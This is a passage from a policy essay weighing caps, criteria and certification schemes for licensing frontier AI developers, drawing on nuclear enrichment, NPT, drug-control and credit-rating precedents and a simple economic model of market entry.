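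AI developers might also change methods and reach a dangerous capability below the licensing threshold. The number of developers with dangerous models would then grow without breaching a cap of three, so negotiators would need to review the definition of the licensed activity at least as often as they review the cap.

### Uranium enrichment: a closed list proposed

Natural uranium contains less than 1% of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment raises this share to 3–5% for most power reactors, or to about 90% for bombs, and the same kind of machine can do both. Reprocessing used reactor fuel extracts plutonium, which can also go into bombs. A country with an enrichment or reprocessing plant is much closer to a weapon than one that only runs reactors.

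In February 2004, President George W. Bush asked the Nuclear Suppliers Group, then 40 countries that coordinate their nuclear exports, not to sell enrichment technology to any state without "full-scale, functioning" plants. His request followed the exposure of a Pakistani-led smuggling network that had sold such technology. Under his proposal, countries that gave up enrichment and reprocessing would have reliable access to reactor fuel at a reasonable price.

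This was a closed list, and a fact determined which states were on it. The Group of Eight leading economies agreed that summer not to start any new transfers for a year, and later extended the pause. But the suppliers' group decides by consensus, and some of its members might want such plants. Canada, a major uranium exporter, wanted to keep the option of enriching its uranium. Argentina, Brazil and South Africa also resisted new limits on peaceful nuclear technology, which the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) describes as a right of its members. France suggested criteria instead, and in 2008 the United States stopped insisting on a ban.

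The proposal may also have encouraged what it was meant to prevent. Over the next few years, Argentina, Australia, Canada and South Africa all showed new or renewed interest in enrichment. Rising uranium prices gave them another motive, but a country that expects to be barred from enrichment has a reason to start early.

An AI treaty could have the same effect if it promised licenses to every company with a frontier model on some future date. Companies would rush to finish one in time, perhaps by skipping safety tests. Negotiators can avoid this by choosing a date that has already passed, as opium negotiators did with exports in 1950, although the list is then out of date from the start.

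### How restrictive the criteria proved

The suppliers adopted their criteria in June 2011. A buyer has to belong to the NPT and comply with it, accept international inspection of all its nuclear material, and have adequate export controls, security and safety rules. It must also accept the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors wider access, or, until it does, belong to a regional inspection system. That alternative suited Argentina and Brazil, which inspect each other and had not signed the protocol.

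India objected to the new criteria. Although the group had exempted it from some export rules in 2008, the criteria excluded it from enrichment technology because it has never joined the NPT.

Dozens of countries could qualify on paper, but in practice the criteria have been about as restrictive as the list would have been. No supplier appears to have given any country its first enrichment plant since 2011. The guidelines don't oblige anyone to sell. They also tell suppliers to avoid sharing designs where they can, so a buyer would probably get sealed machines that it could run but not copy, which makes a plant less attractive to a country that wants its own industry. After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, nuclear power also grew more slowly than many governments had expected, which reduced demand for new enrichment plants.

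So the number stayed low without a rule fixing it, and the countries that objected kept a chance of qualifying. This made agreement easier, though such a chance may not always mean much. AI companies that met every published criterion and never received a license would soon regard the criteria as a closed list. They could reasonably ask for written reasons and an appeal.

Criteria also allow exceptions without a new agreement. In November 2025 the United States said it would support a process leading to civilian enrichment and reprocessing in South Korea. Bush's rule would have made South Korea ineligible, so the suppliers would have had to change the rule or ignore it. Governments that worry about the spread of enrichment may consider the flexibility of criteria a disadvantage.

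Neither approach could do much about countries that didn't buy openly. Iran and North Korea built enrichment plants with their own engineers and help from the smuggling network.

### Five nuclear-weapon states in law, nine in practice

The NPT defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Only the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China had done so, and no other country can now qualify.

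The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty still recognizes only five nuclear-weapon states, although four more countries now have nuclear weapons. India, Pakistan and Israel (which has never confirmed its arsenal) did not sign the treaty. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003, but many parties don't recognize that withdrawal, according to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026). Changing the legal number would require an amendment approved by a majority of the parties, including all five nuclear-weapon states.

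The legal count of five is therefore too low, and the treaty's inspections don't cover the arsenals of the other four. But moving the date forward would reward countries for building weapons. A nuclear-armed state outside the five can join the treaty only by giving up its weapons, as South Africa did in 1991 after dismantling six bombs. The fixed date may have helped keep the total down. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries could have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Alliances, cost and American pressure also discouraged countries from building them.

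Illegally training a frontier model should likewise not earn a company a license. If it did, every excluded company would have a reason to try. But this does not justify excluding a company that obeyed the rules, waited and met every safety condition. The NPT's drafters wanted no new nuclear powers at all. States that license AI development have accepted that some of it will continue, so they need another reason to bar a safe newcomer permanently.

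### Names age faster than numbers

A fixed number has advantages over criteria. Under a cap of three, anyone can check whether a fourth company has a license. An authority under pressure from a government or a large company can't admit another developer by interpreting a technical requirement loosely. Raising the cap would require a public decision, which the other parties would notice.

Capping the number of licensees would bring these advantages without naming the developers. Suppose a treaty names three developers, and each has a 10% chance per year of falling behind the frontier or closing. The chance that all three still belong on the list is 73% after one year, 53% after two and 21% after five. If the treaty instead capped licensees at three and let new applicants fill vacancies, there would still be three capable licensees, though a newcomer would have to wait for one of them to fail.

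The right number of developers can also change. A cap of three might be sensible while inspectors lack good instruments, but too low once they have them, or too high if a single accident becomes far more dangerous. Negotiators can't predict these changes well, so they would do better to agree on how to adjust the cap.

### Scheduled review and changes by vote

A scheduled review makes governments look at the number, but they also need the power to change it. NPT members have met every five years since 1975 to review the treaty, but the five nuclear-weapon states are the same as in 1967.

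American drug rules show the opposite problem, a list that was easy to change but still went out of date. The United States lets manufacturers import poppy straw and opium from only seven countries. Yugoslavia, which had broken up by 1992, stayed on the list until 2008, when the Drug Enforcement Administration replaced it with Spain through an ordinary regulation. A deadline might have made the agency act sooner.

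A treaty can combine the two by putting the cap in an annex that a vote can change. Under the Single Convention, the UN drug commission can add a drug to the treaty's schedules or move it between them without amending the treaty, although any party has 90 days to ask the Economic and Social Council to review the decision. The Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals lets two thirds of its parties tighten the limits for everyone, if they include a majority of both developed and developing countries.

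The size of the majority needed to raise a cap greatly affects the chance of raising it. Suppose ten states vote, and each has an independent 90% chance of agreeing. The vote succeeds only 35% of the time if all ten must agree, but 99% of the time if seven are enough. States don't vote independently, and those with licensees have a common reason to refuse. If three equal licensees become four and the market doesn't grow, each of the original three loses a quarter of its sales.

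The leading AI powers would probably not join a treaty that let others outvote them on the number of licensees. A compromise would require their consent to raise the cap but not to lower it, or the reverse, depending on whether states were more afraid of setting it too high or too low. Requiring their consent for both would make the cap almost as hard to change as the number of nuclear-weapon states under the NPT.

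### A cap that expires

If the cap continues until states agree to change it, a government whose companies already have licenses can refuse every proposal and lose nothing. An expiry date gives leverage to governments whose companies are still waiting for licenses, because they can refuse to renew the cap until the others offer them something.

Finke surveyed the exit terms of arms-control and environmental treaties and found several with fixed periods. START, the 1991 US-Soviet nuclear arms treaty, had a term of 15 years and could be extended five years at a time. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 gave five navies fixed shares of battleship tonnage, with Japan allowed three tons for every five allowed to Britain or the United States. Japan came to resent its share, gave notice in 1934 and was free of the limits after 1936.

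None of these treaties included a test for whether it had achieved its purpose and could end. Finke suggests that states agreeing to limit AI training could create an organization at the start to work out conditions for ending the limit. The states would have five years to accept those conditions. If they couldn't agree, they could extend the limit by two years or let it end. A state could also withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, roughly the shortest time anyone has taken to build a frontier data center.

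This plan would limit computing power rather than the number of developers, and five years looks long for a cap. The calculation above gives only a one-in-five chance that three named companies would all still belong on a list by then. An earlier review, perhaps after two years, would better suit the industry's pace.

Finke points out that fixed dates are easy to verify but arrive whether or not the danger has passed, and that companies can prepare to resume as soon as a limit ends. An excluded developer might build data centers and hire researchers in advance.

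A waiting developer's preparations matter less if the cap expires but the licensing rules remain. It would still have to pass the safety tests, admit inspectors and accept any limit on pace before it could train at the frontier. If it was ready to do this, its preparations would make it a better licensee. The treaty should therefore put the cap and the license conditions in separate articles, so that a failed vote on one does not end the other.

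The inspectorate would need to prepare for the same date. If ten companies applied on the day a cap of three ended, it might have to assess them with staff and equipment meant for three, and governments would press it to hurry. States could instead phase the cap out by admitting two more developers every six months, which would take two and a half years for ten applicants. They could let the authority postpone a step if it lacked inspectors, but they would have to limit the number of postponements, because existing licensees would have an interest in keeping the authority short of staff.

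## Certification without a cap: the proposed International AI Organization

The opium convention of 1961 and the enrichment criteria of 2011 let countries qualify instead of naming them. An AI treaty could do the same from the start, without a cap. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes doing this through an International AI Organization (IAIO), which would certify states. Certified states would then license their own developers, and the proposal sets no limit on how many.

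### How certifying states would work

The proposed International AI Organization is modeled on civil aviation regulation. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, audits how well each state supervises its airlines and publishes the results. It can't ground an airline, but the US Federal Aviation Administration can bar a country's airlines if it finds that country's supervision inadequate. China and the European Union have similar policies.

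The IAIO would write minimum standards together with national regulators, then check that each state had put them into law and could enforce them. Trager and colleagues sketch standards under which a state would issue three kinds of license. Developers would need the first to train and release any model above a threshold, for example 10²⁴ FLOP. A company that trained models with more than a certain amount of computing power would also need a second license, for the company itself. Data centers with more than about 1,000 advanced chips would need the third, and would lose it if they rented computing power to an unlicensed developer.

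National regulators would normally inspect developers, because states with leading developers fear that international inspectors would pass on their secrets. The IAIO's workload would therefore depend mostly on how many states have frontier developers. The thirteen or more companies at or near the frontier in late 2026 were all American or Chinese, so it would have had two regulators to assess. A seventh American developer would add much less to its work than the first developer in a third country. This weakens one of the main arguments for a cap, but only at the international level, since the American and Chinese regulators would still have to inspect every company.

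Those regulators might also go easy on their own country's companies. To catch this, the IAIO could assess the results of each country's regulation as well as its laws, as the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) does when it rates countries on 11 outcomes of their anti-money-laundering work. States too small to run a regulator could ask the IAIO to inspect their developers.

The proposal covers only civilian AI. A state could run a frontier project for its army or intelligence services without a license, so the world could have more frontier developers than licensees even if everyone obeyed the rules.

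### Trade restrictions as the penalty

Certified states would refuse to import products made with AI from uncertified states and could also stop selling them advanced chips. Trager and colleagues suggest making these restrictions a condition of certification. Punishing a treaty violator usually requires some government to take the initiative and bear the burden. If every member already had the restrictions in its law, the penalty would apply unless governments acted to stop it. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that the arrangement could collapse if one or two large markets left.

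The import rule would be hard to apply. A German company that buys machine parts may not know which AI model the supplier's engineers used to design them. It would need records from every stage of production, like those the timber trade keeps to show where wood came from.

The rule would also hurt the states that enforced it. If the United States lost its certificate, those states would have to give up the models of most leading developers. They would be more willing to do this if they could buy comparable models from another certified state. Trade penalties are therefore more credible when several states have frontier developers, much as a threat to revoke a license is more credible when there are several licensees.

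### Belfield's agency and chip agreement

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield 2024) proposes restricting chip exports instead of imports. An International AI Agency, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would set standards, monitor developers, data centers, and national regulators, and perhaps one day send its own inspectors. Under a separate Secure Chips Agreement, members would not export large quantities of the best AI chips to any state that failed the agency's checks.

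Only a handful of countries help make these chips, so Belfield thinks the agreement would need active support from only the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. A state could stockpile chips before it broke the rules, but newer generations would soon outperform them.

He expected the agency to consist of American allies, without China, partly because China objects to existing chip controls and partly because the allies fear espionage. Such an agency would not have covered about half of the companies near the frontier in November 2026, because seven of them were Chinese.

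Belfield wrote that regulators could concentrate on the 5 to 10 biggest companies. He was predicting how many could afford frontier training and did not propose a limit. His paper also explores a joint project of the United States, its allies and their companies, which would eventually absorb the remaining Western projects. The agency and the chip agreement could work with either arrangement, so neither determines how many developers there should be.

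### The testing body Hassabis proposed

Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, published a more limited plan in July 2026. *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* called for an American standards body that would choose benchmarks and a qualifying score. Any organization whose model reached that score would become a "Frontier Lab". At first, these labs would voluntarily submit their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could offer it in the United States. The rules would apply to models from any country, and weaker models would be exempt.

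His model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private, industry-funded organization that regulates American stockbrokers. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises FINRA and, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Fortune (2026), would supervise the AI body too. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Amodei would prefer a federal agency like the FAA that could block releases from the start.

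None of these plans limits the number of developers.

| Plan | What it examines | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| IAIO | National laws and regulators | No trade in AI products and possibly no chips |
| Belfield's agency and chip agreement | National rules, developers and data centers | No advanced chips |
| Hassabis's standards body | Models that reach a benchmark score | Eventually, no release in the United States |
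| Amodei's agency | Models above a computing threshold | The government blocks or reverses the release |

The last two would control release and leave training mostly alone, though Hassabis says his proposed body could coordinate a slowdown if the situation became serious enough.

### Who could start such a regime

By early December 2026 no government had set up any of these bodies. The Trump administration drafted an executive order for a self-regulatory organization, but the plan stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. The administration's voluntary accord with AI companies did move ahead. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the signatories promised to hire external auditors by the end of December and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027.

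The leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission went further in September, calling for mandatory testing and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). In November, six governments and ten AI companies signed a "Paris call" for common technical standards and some independent testing. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, and BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* points out that nobody has explained how the signatories would enforce it. The UN General Assembly was due to discuss responsible AI on 15 December, and it was still undecided who may enforce any rules (Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*).

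Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the US Federal Communications Commission, has noted that international standards for banks and against money laundering worked because countries faced consequences for ignoring them, TechCentral reports. The signatories of the Paris call could impose such consequences only by restricting their own access to American and Chinese models. The Netherlands is an exception because it could restrict sales of ASML's lithography machines, though it would probably not do so against the United States.

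### How entry costs produce a number

Even when the law sets no maximum, only so many companies can make a living in a market. A standard economic model, named after the French mathematician Antoine Augustin Cournot, shows what determines how many. Suppose all firms sell the same product, and its price is

p = a − bQ

Here Q is the total amount sold, a is the highest price any customer would pay, and b is how much the price falls with each additional unit sold. Each unit costs c to supply. Before selling anything, each firm must also pay a fixed cost F, which for an AI developer would include training the model and meeting the license conditions.

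A firm that sells q units chooses q while taking its rivals' sales as given. One more unit earns it p − c but lowers the price of its other units by b each, so it stops expanding when p − c = bq. With n equal firms, Q is nq, and therefore

a − bnq − c = bq, so q = (a − c) / (b(n + 1))

Each firm's profit is (p − c)q − F. Because p − c equals bq, this is bq² − F, or

(a − c)² / (b(n + 1)²) − F

New firms enter as long as they can expect a profit. Entry stops when profit reaches zero, at

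N = (a − c)/√(bF) − 1

The market supports N firms, rounded down to a whole number. If a − c = 100, b = 1 and F = 100, then N is 100/10 − 1, or nine. If a regulator's conditions raise F to 400, N is 100/20 − 1, or four. Quadrupling the fixed cost excludes five of the nine firms, although the law still allows anyone to apply.

Market growth has the opposite effect. If there are ten times as many customers, b is a tenth as large, and F can rise tenfold without reducing the number of firms. Rising training costs therefore don't mean fewer developers as long as sales keep up.

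A treaty could also bring the number of firms to four with a cap or a license fee. The totals below use the same figures. Customers' gain is the most they would have been willing to pay minus what they do pay.

| Rule | Firms | Customers' gain | Firms' profit | Fees to the state | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open entry | 9 | 4,050 | 0 | 0 | 4,050 |
| Cap of four | 4 | 3,200 | 1,200 | 0 | 4,400 |
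| Conditions that cost each firm 300 | 4 | 3,200 | 0 | 0 | 3,200 |
| License fee of 300 | 4 | 3,200 | 0 | 1,200 | 4,400 |

The total is higher under the cap than under open entry because five firms no longer spend 100 each developing the same product. But customers lose 850, and the four protected firms gain 1,200. A fee would give that gain to the public instead. The total is lowest under expensive conditions, so a state should not use them just to limit the number of firms. They would still be worth having if they prevented more than 850 in expected harm.

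The model attributes little benefit to competition because it assumes that all firms sell identical products and never improve them. With nine AI developers, customers would have more choice, and someone would be more likely to find a safer method. The calculation also leaves out power concentration and the risk of losing a licensee. It casts doubt on the idea that open entry always produces the best number of developers, but only weakly supports choosing four.

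### Compliance costs and training costs

Belfield judges that compliance would cost a frontier developer only a small fraction of what it spends on development, though he gives no figure. As a rough illustration, a developer that employed 200 people on compliance at $500,000 each, and spent another $100 million on outside tests and security, would pay $200 million a year.

In 2024 he estimated that a frontier training run cost $10–100 million, counting only that run's share of the cost of its chips. On past trends, he predicted that a run two generations after GPT-4 would cost $1–10 billion and the computing cluster used for it $10–100 billion. If a developer's fixed cost is $10 billion, compliance adds 2% to it. In a market that would otherwise support nine firms, this lowers the number of firms by only 0.1. If the fixed cost is $1 billion, compliance adds 20% and the number falls from 9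 to about 8.1. On these assumptions, the cost of training limits entry at the frontier far more than the cost of compliance.

Waiting for approval is expensive too. If investors expect a return of 10% a year on $10 billion, a 30-day review costs about $80 million in delayed income. A 90-day wait, the upper end of the range Anthropic wants for all developers, costs about $250 million, more than staff and testing combined in the example.

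For smaller developers, however, compliance could cost far more than training. AI as Normal Technology's *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, written when GPT-4 was among the best models, estimates that Falcon, then a leading open-source model, cost less than $1 million to train. Training used 384 chips for 60 days. If those chips ran at 40% of their top speed, they performed about 2.5 × 10²³ operations, a quarter of the 10²⁴ FLOP threshold in the IAIO example. At that rate, a run at the threshold would have cost at most $4 million, a fiftieth of the cost of compliance.

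A low compute threshold combined with heavy conditions would eliminate developers far from the frontier. Trager and colleagues offer 10²⁴ FLOP only as an illustration and expect regulators to adjust it. States could also set lighter conditions for smaller models.

### Moving the cut-off

Hassabis would use test scores to decide which developers fall under the rules, so the number covered would depend on the passing mark. The table illustrates this with Artificial Analysis's index of 27 October 2026, in which the best model scored 58. The last column assumes that each developer's best score rises by five points while the mark stays the same.

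| Passing mark | Developers that reached it in October | After a five-point rise |
|---|---|---|
| 55 | 2 | 3 |
| 50 | 3 | At least 4 |
| 46 | At least 4 | At least 4 |

These developers would have to follow the rules, and some might fail the safety tests. Raising the threshold makes the regime smaller but lets more developers work outside it. Lowering a cap, by contrast, forces more developers to stop.

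Hassabis wants the benchmarks updated regularly, which would keep the threshold close to the frontier. Whoever updated them would in effect decide how many developers the rules covered. A developer might also deliberately score low on the tests to avoid the rules. According to TechCentral, Hassabis told Axios that being a Frontier Lab would carry prestige. Prestige may not be enough to prevent low scoring once the status can delay a product.

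Regulators also could not base a license to train on test scores because, as Belfield notes, they often learn what a model can do only after its developer has trained it. The license would have to depend on something known in advance, such as the planned amount of computing.

### Whether licensing protects the leaders

Critics say licensing would strengthen the companies that already lead. AI as Normal Technology argues that if only a handful of companies could build the best models, thousands of products would share the same flaws, and those companies would have great influence over public opinion. It describes the companies' lobbying for licenses as regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it.

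If training a frontier model already costs billions, a license adds little to the leading companies' advantage. The objection that licensing protects them is more persuasive for conditions that a new company can't meet quickly by spending money. Under the IAIO proposal, for example, a company would have to document its past compliance to obtain a license, which a new company couldn't do. Regulators could let it build a record with smaller models, or give it a provisional license with closer inspection.

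The leaders could also influence the tests. Hassabis proposes that the industry provide most of the money and that the standards body at first develop its tests in consultation with the leading labs. He expects the body to write its own secret tests later and wants independent experts and open-source representatives on its board. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy doubt that the makeup of the board is enough to prevent this influence. FINRA already requires public members to outnumber industry members, but people worry that the public members acquire conflicts of interest over time. The three would let AI companies pay for shared testing equipment but not for deciding what counts as safe.

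AI as Normal Technology also argues that licensing wouldn't work for long. Between 2012 and 2019, the cost of training an image classifier to a fixed level of performance fell by a factor of 44. If the fixed cost of reaching today's frontier fell as fast while demand stayed the same, the number of firms predicted by the entry formula would rise from 9 to 65 in seven years. Raising the licensing threshold with the frontier would avoid the need for 65 licenses, but by then dozens of companies could build systems that only licensees may build today.

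AI as Normal Technology concludes that licensing would gain a few years at most. Even that could be enough time to fix vulnerable software or develop better safety methods. Whether the extra time justifies the burden of licensing depends mainly on how dangerous a capability is when it first appears.

A lighter rule might preserve some of this benefit. Federico Fusco of Alfaisal University proposes that developers confidentially notify a regulator of models with serious cyber capabilities, assess the risks and restrict who can use them. Biometric Update reports that he explicitly does not want a licensing regime. Newcomers would find this easier than licensing, but a regulator that only receives notifications can't stop an unsafe developer from training a model.

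### Criteria that conceal a number

Officials who wanted only three licensees could write conditions that only three companies meet. Computer security requirements would be an easy way to do this. The research organization RAND has defined five levels of protection against theft, and in 2024 Belfield wrote that no company had reached the third. If so, no company would have qualified at the time for a license that required level three.

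At the highest levels, companies may need help from their country's intelligence agencies. A government could then choose its licensees by deciding which companies to help, without refusing any application. To prevent this, the treaty could require a state to offer the same help to every applicant that meets the other conditions.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei would let the government block a model only over cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, or automated research that speeds up these dangers. He also asks for protection against political favoritism and arbitrary decisions. These safeguards would help within the licensing law, but governments have other powers, including export controls, which none of the new bodies would take away. According to TechCentral, the R Street Institute, an American think tank, called the export-control order against Fable 5 "a standing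 policy tool" that officials could use against any inconvenient company.

The IAIO would offer new applicants little protection either, because it would check only whether states are strict enough, so a state that refused every new applicant could keep its certificate. Trager and colleagues describe a possible remedy from electrical standards, where an international commission forbids countries to repeat tests that another member has already done, so that they can't use extra tests as an obstacle. An AI treaty could add a similar rule and let the IAIO review refusals. States might resist giving an international body a say in which companies may build AI on their territory.

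### Credit-rating agencies after 2006

Credit-rating agencies judge how likely borrowers are to repay their debts. Starting in 1975, the SEC formally recognized some of them, and financial firms could use those agencies' ratings to meet certain legal requirements. SEC staff granted recognition through individual letters, without clear published criteria, and applicants could wait for years. Only five agencies were recognized in 2006.

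That year Congress replaced the letters with registration. An agency generally needed three years in business and statements from ten large investors who used its ratings. The SEC then had 90 days to register the agency or begin proceedings to refuse it. By mid-2008, ten agencies had registered, and the number has stayed close to ten since.

Open criteria doubled the number of agencies but barely changed the market. More than a decade later, the three largest agencies still had about 95% of outstanding ratings. S&P had roughly 50%, Moody's 32% and Fitch 13%. Economists often measure concentration by adding the squares of the shares. Dividing 1 by that sum gives the equivalent number of equal-sized firms, which here is about 2.7. Smaller agencies did better in a few specialties, such as insurance.

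Registration didn't remove the largest rating agencies' main advantage, which is that investors know them. Many investment funds' rules mention these agencies by name, so a borrower that chooses a newcomer may find fewer buyers for its debt. AI customers can switch more easily, as Fable 5's users did in June 2026. A new developer with a good model might gain customers much faster than a new rating agency, but it would also need far more money to start.

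The criteria kept out at least one large applicant, the Chinese agency Dagong. In 2010 the SEC refused to register Dagong because it doubted that the agency could give American inspectors the records the law required. Dagong called this discrimination. A Chinese AI developer that needed American approval could face the same problem, since Beijing might forbid it to show its models to American inspectors. Under the IAIO, a Chinese regulator would inspect the developer instead, and foreign governments would have to decide whether they trusted that regulator.

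Having more credit rating agencies did not make ratings more careful. The company that issues a bond usually pays for its rating, and with more agencies to choose from, it can look for a generous one. Nguyen and colleagues say this payment arrangement damaged public trust during the 2008 financial crisis. AI developers could similarly look for a lenient evaluator if they chose their own. This could happen under Amodei's proposal, which would allow the government to authorize several private organizations to test models. The government could prevent it by assigning an evaluator to each developer, and several evaluators could still share the work.
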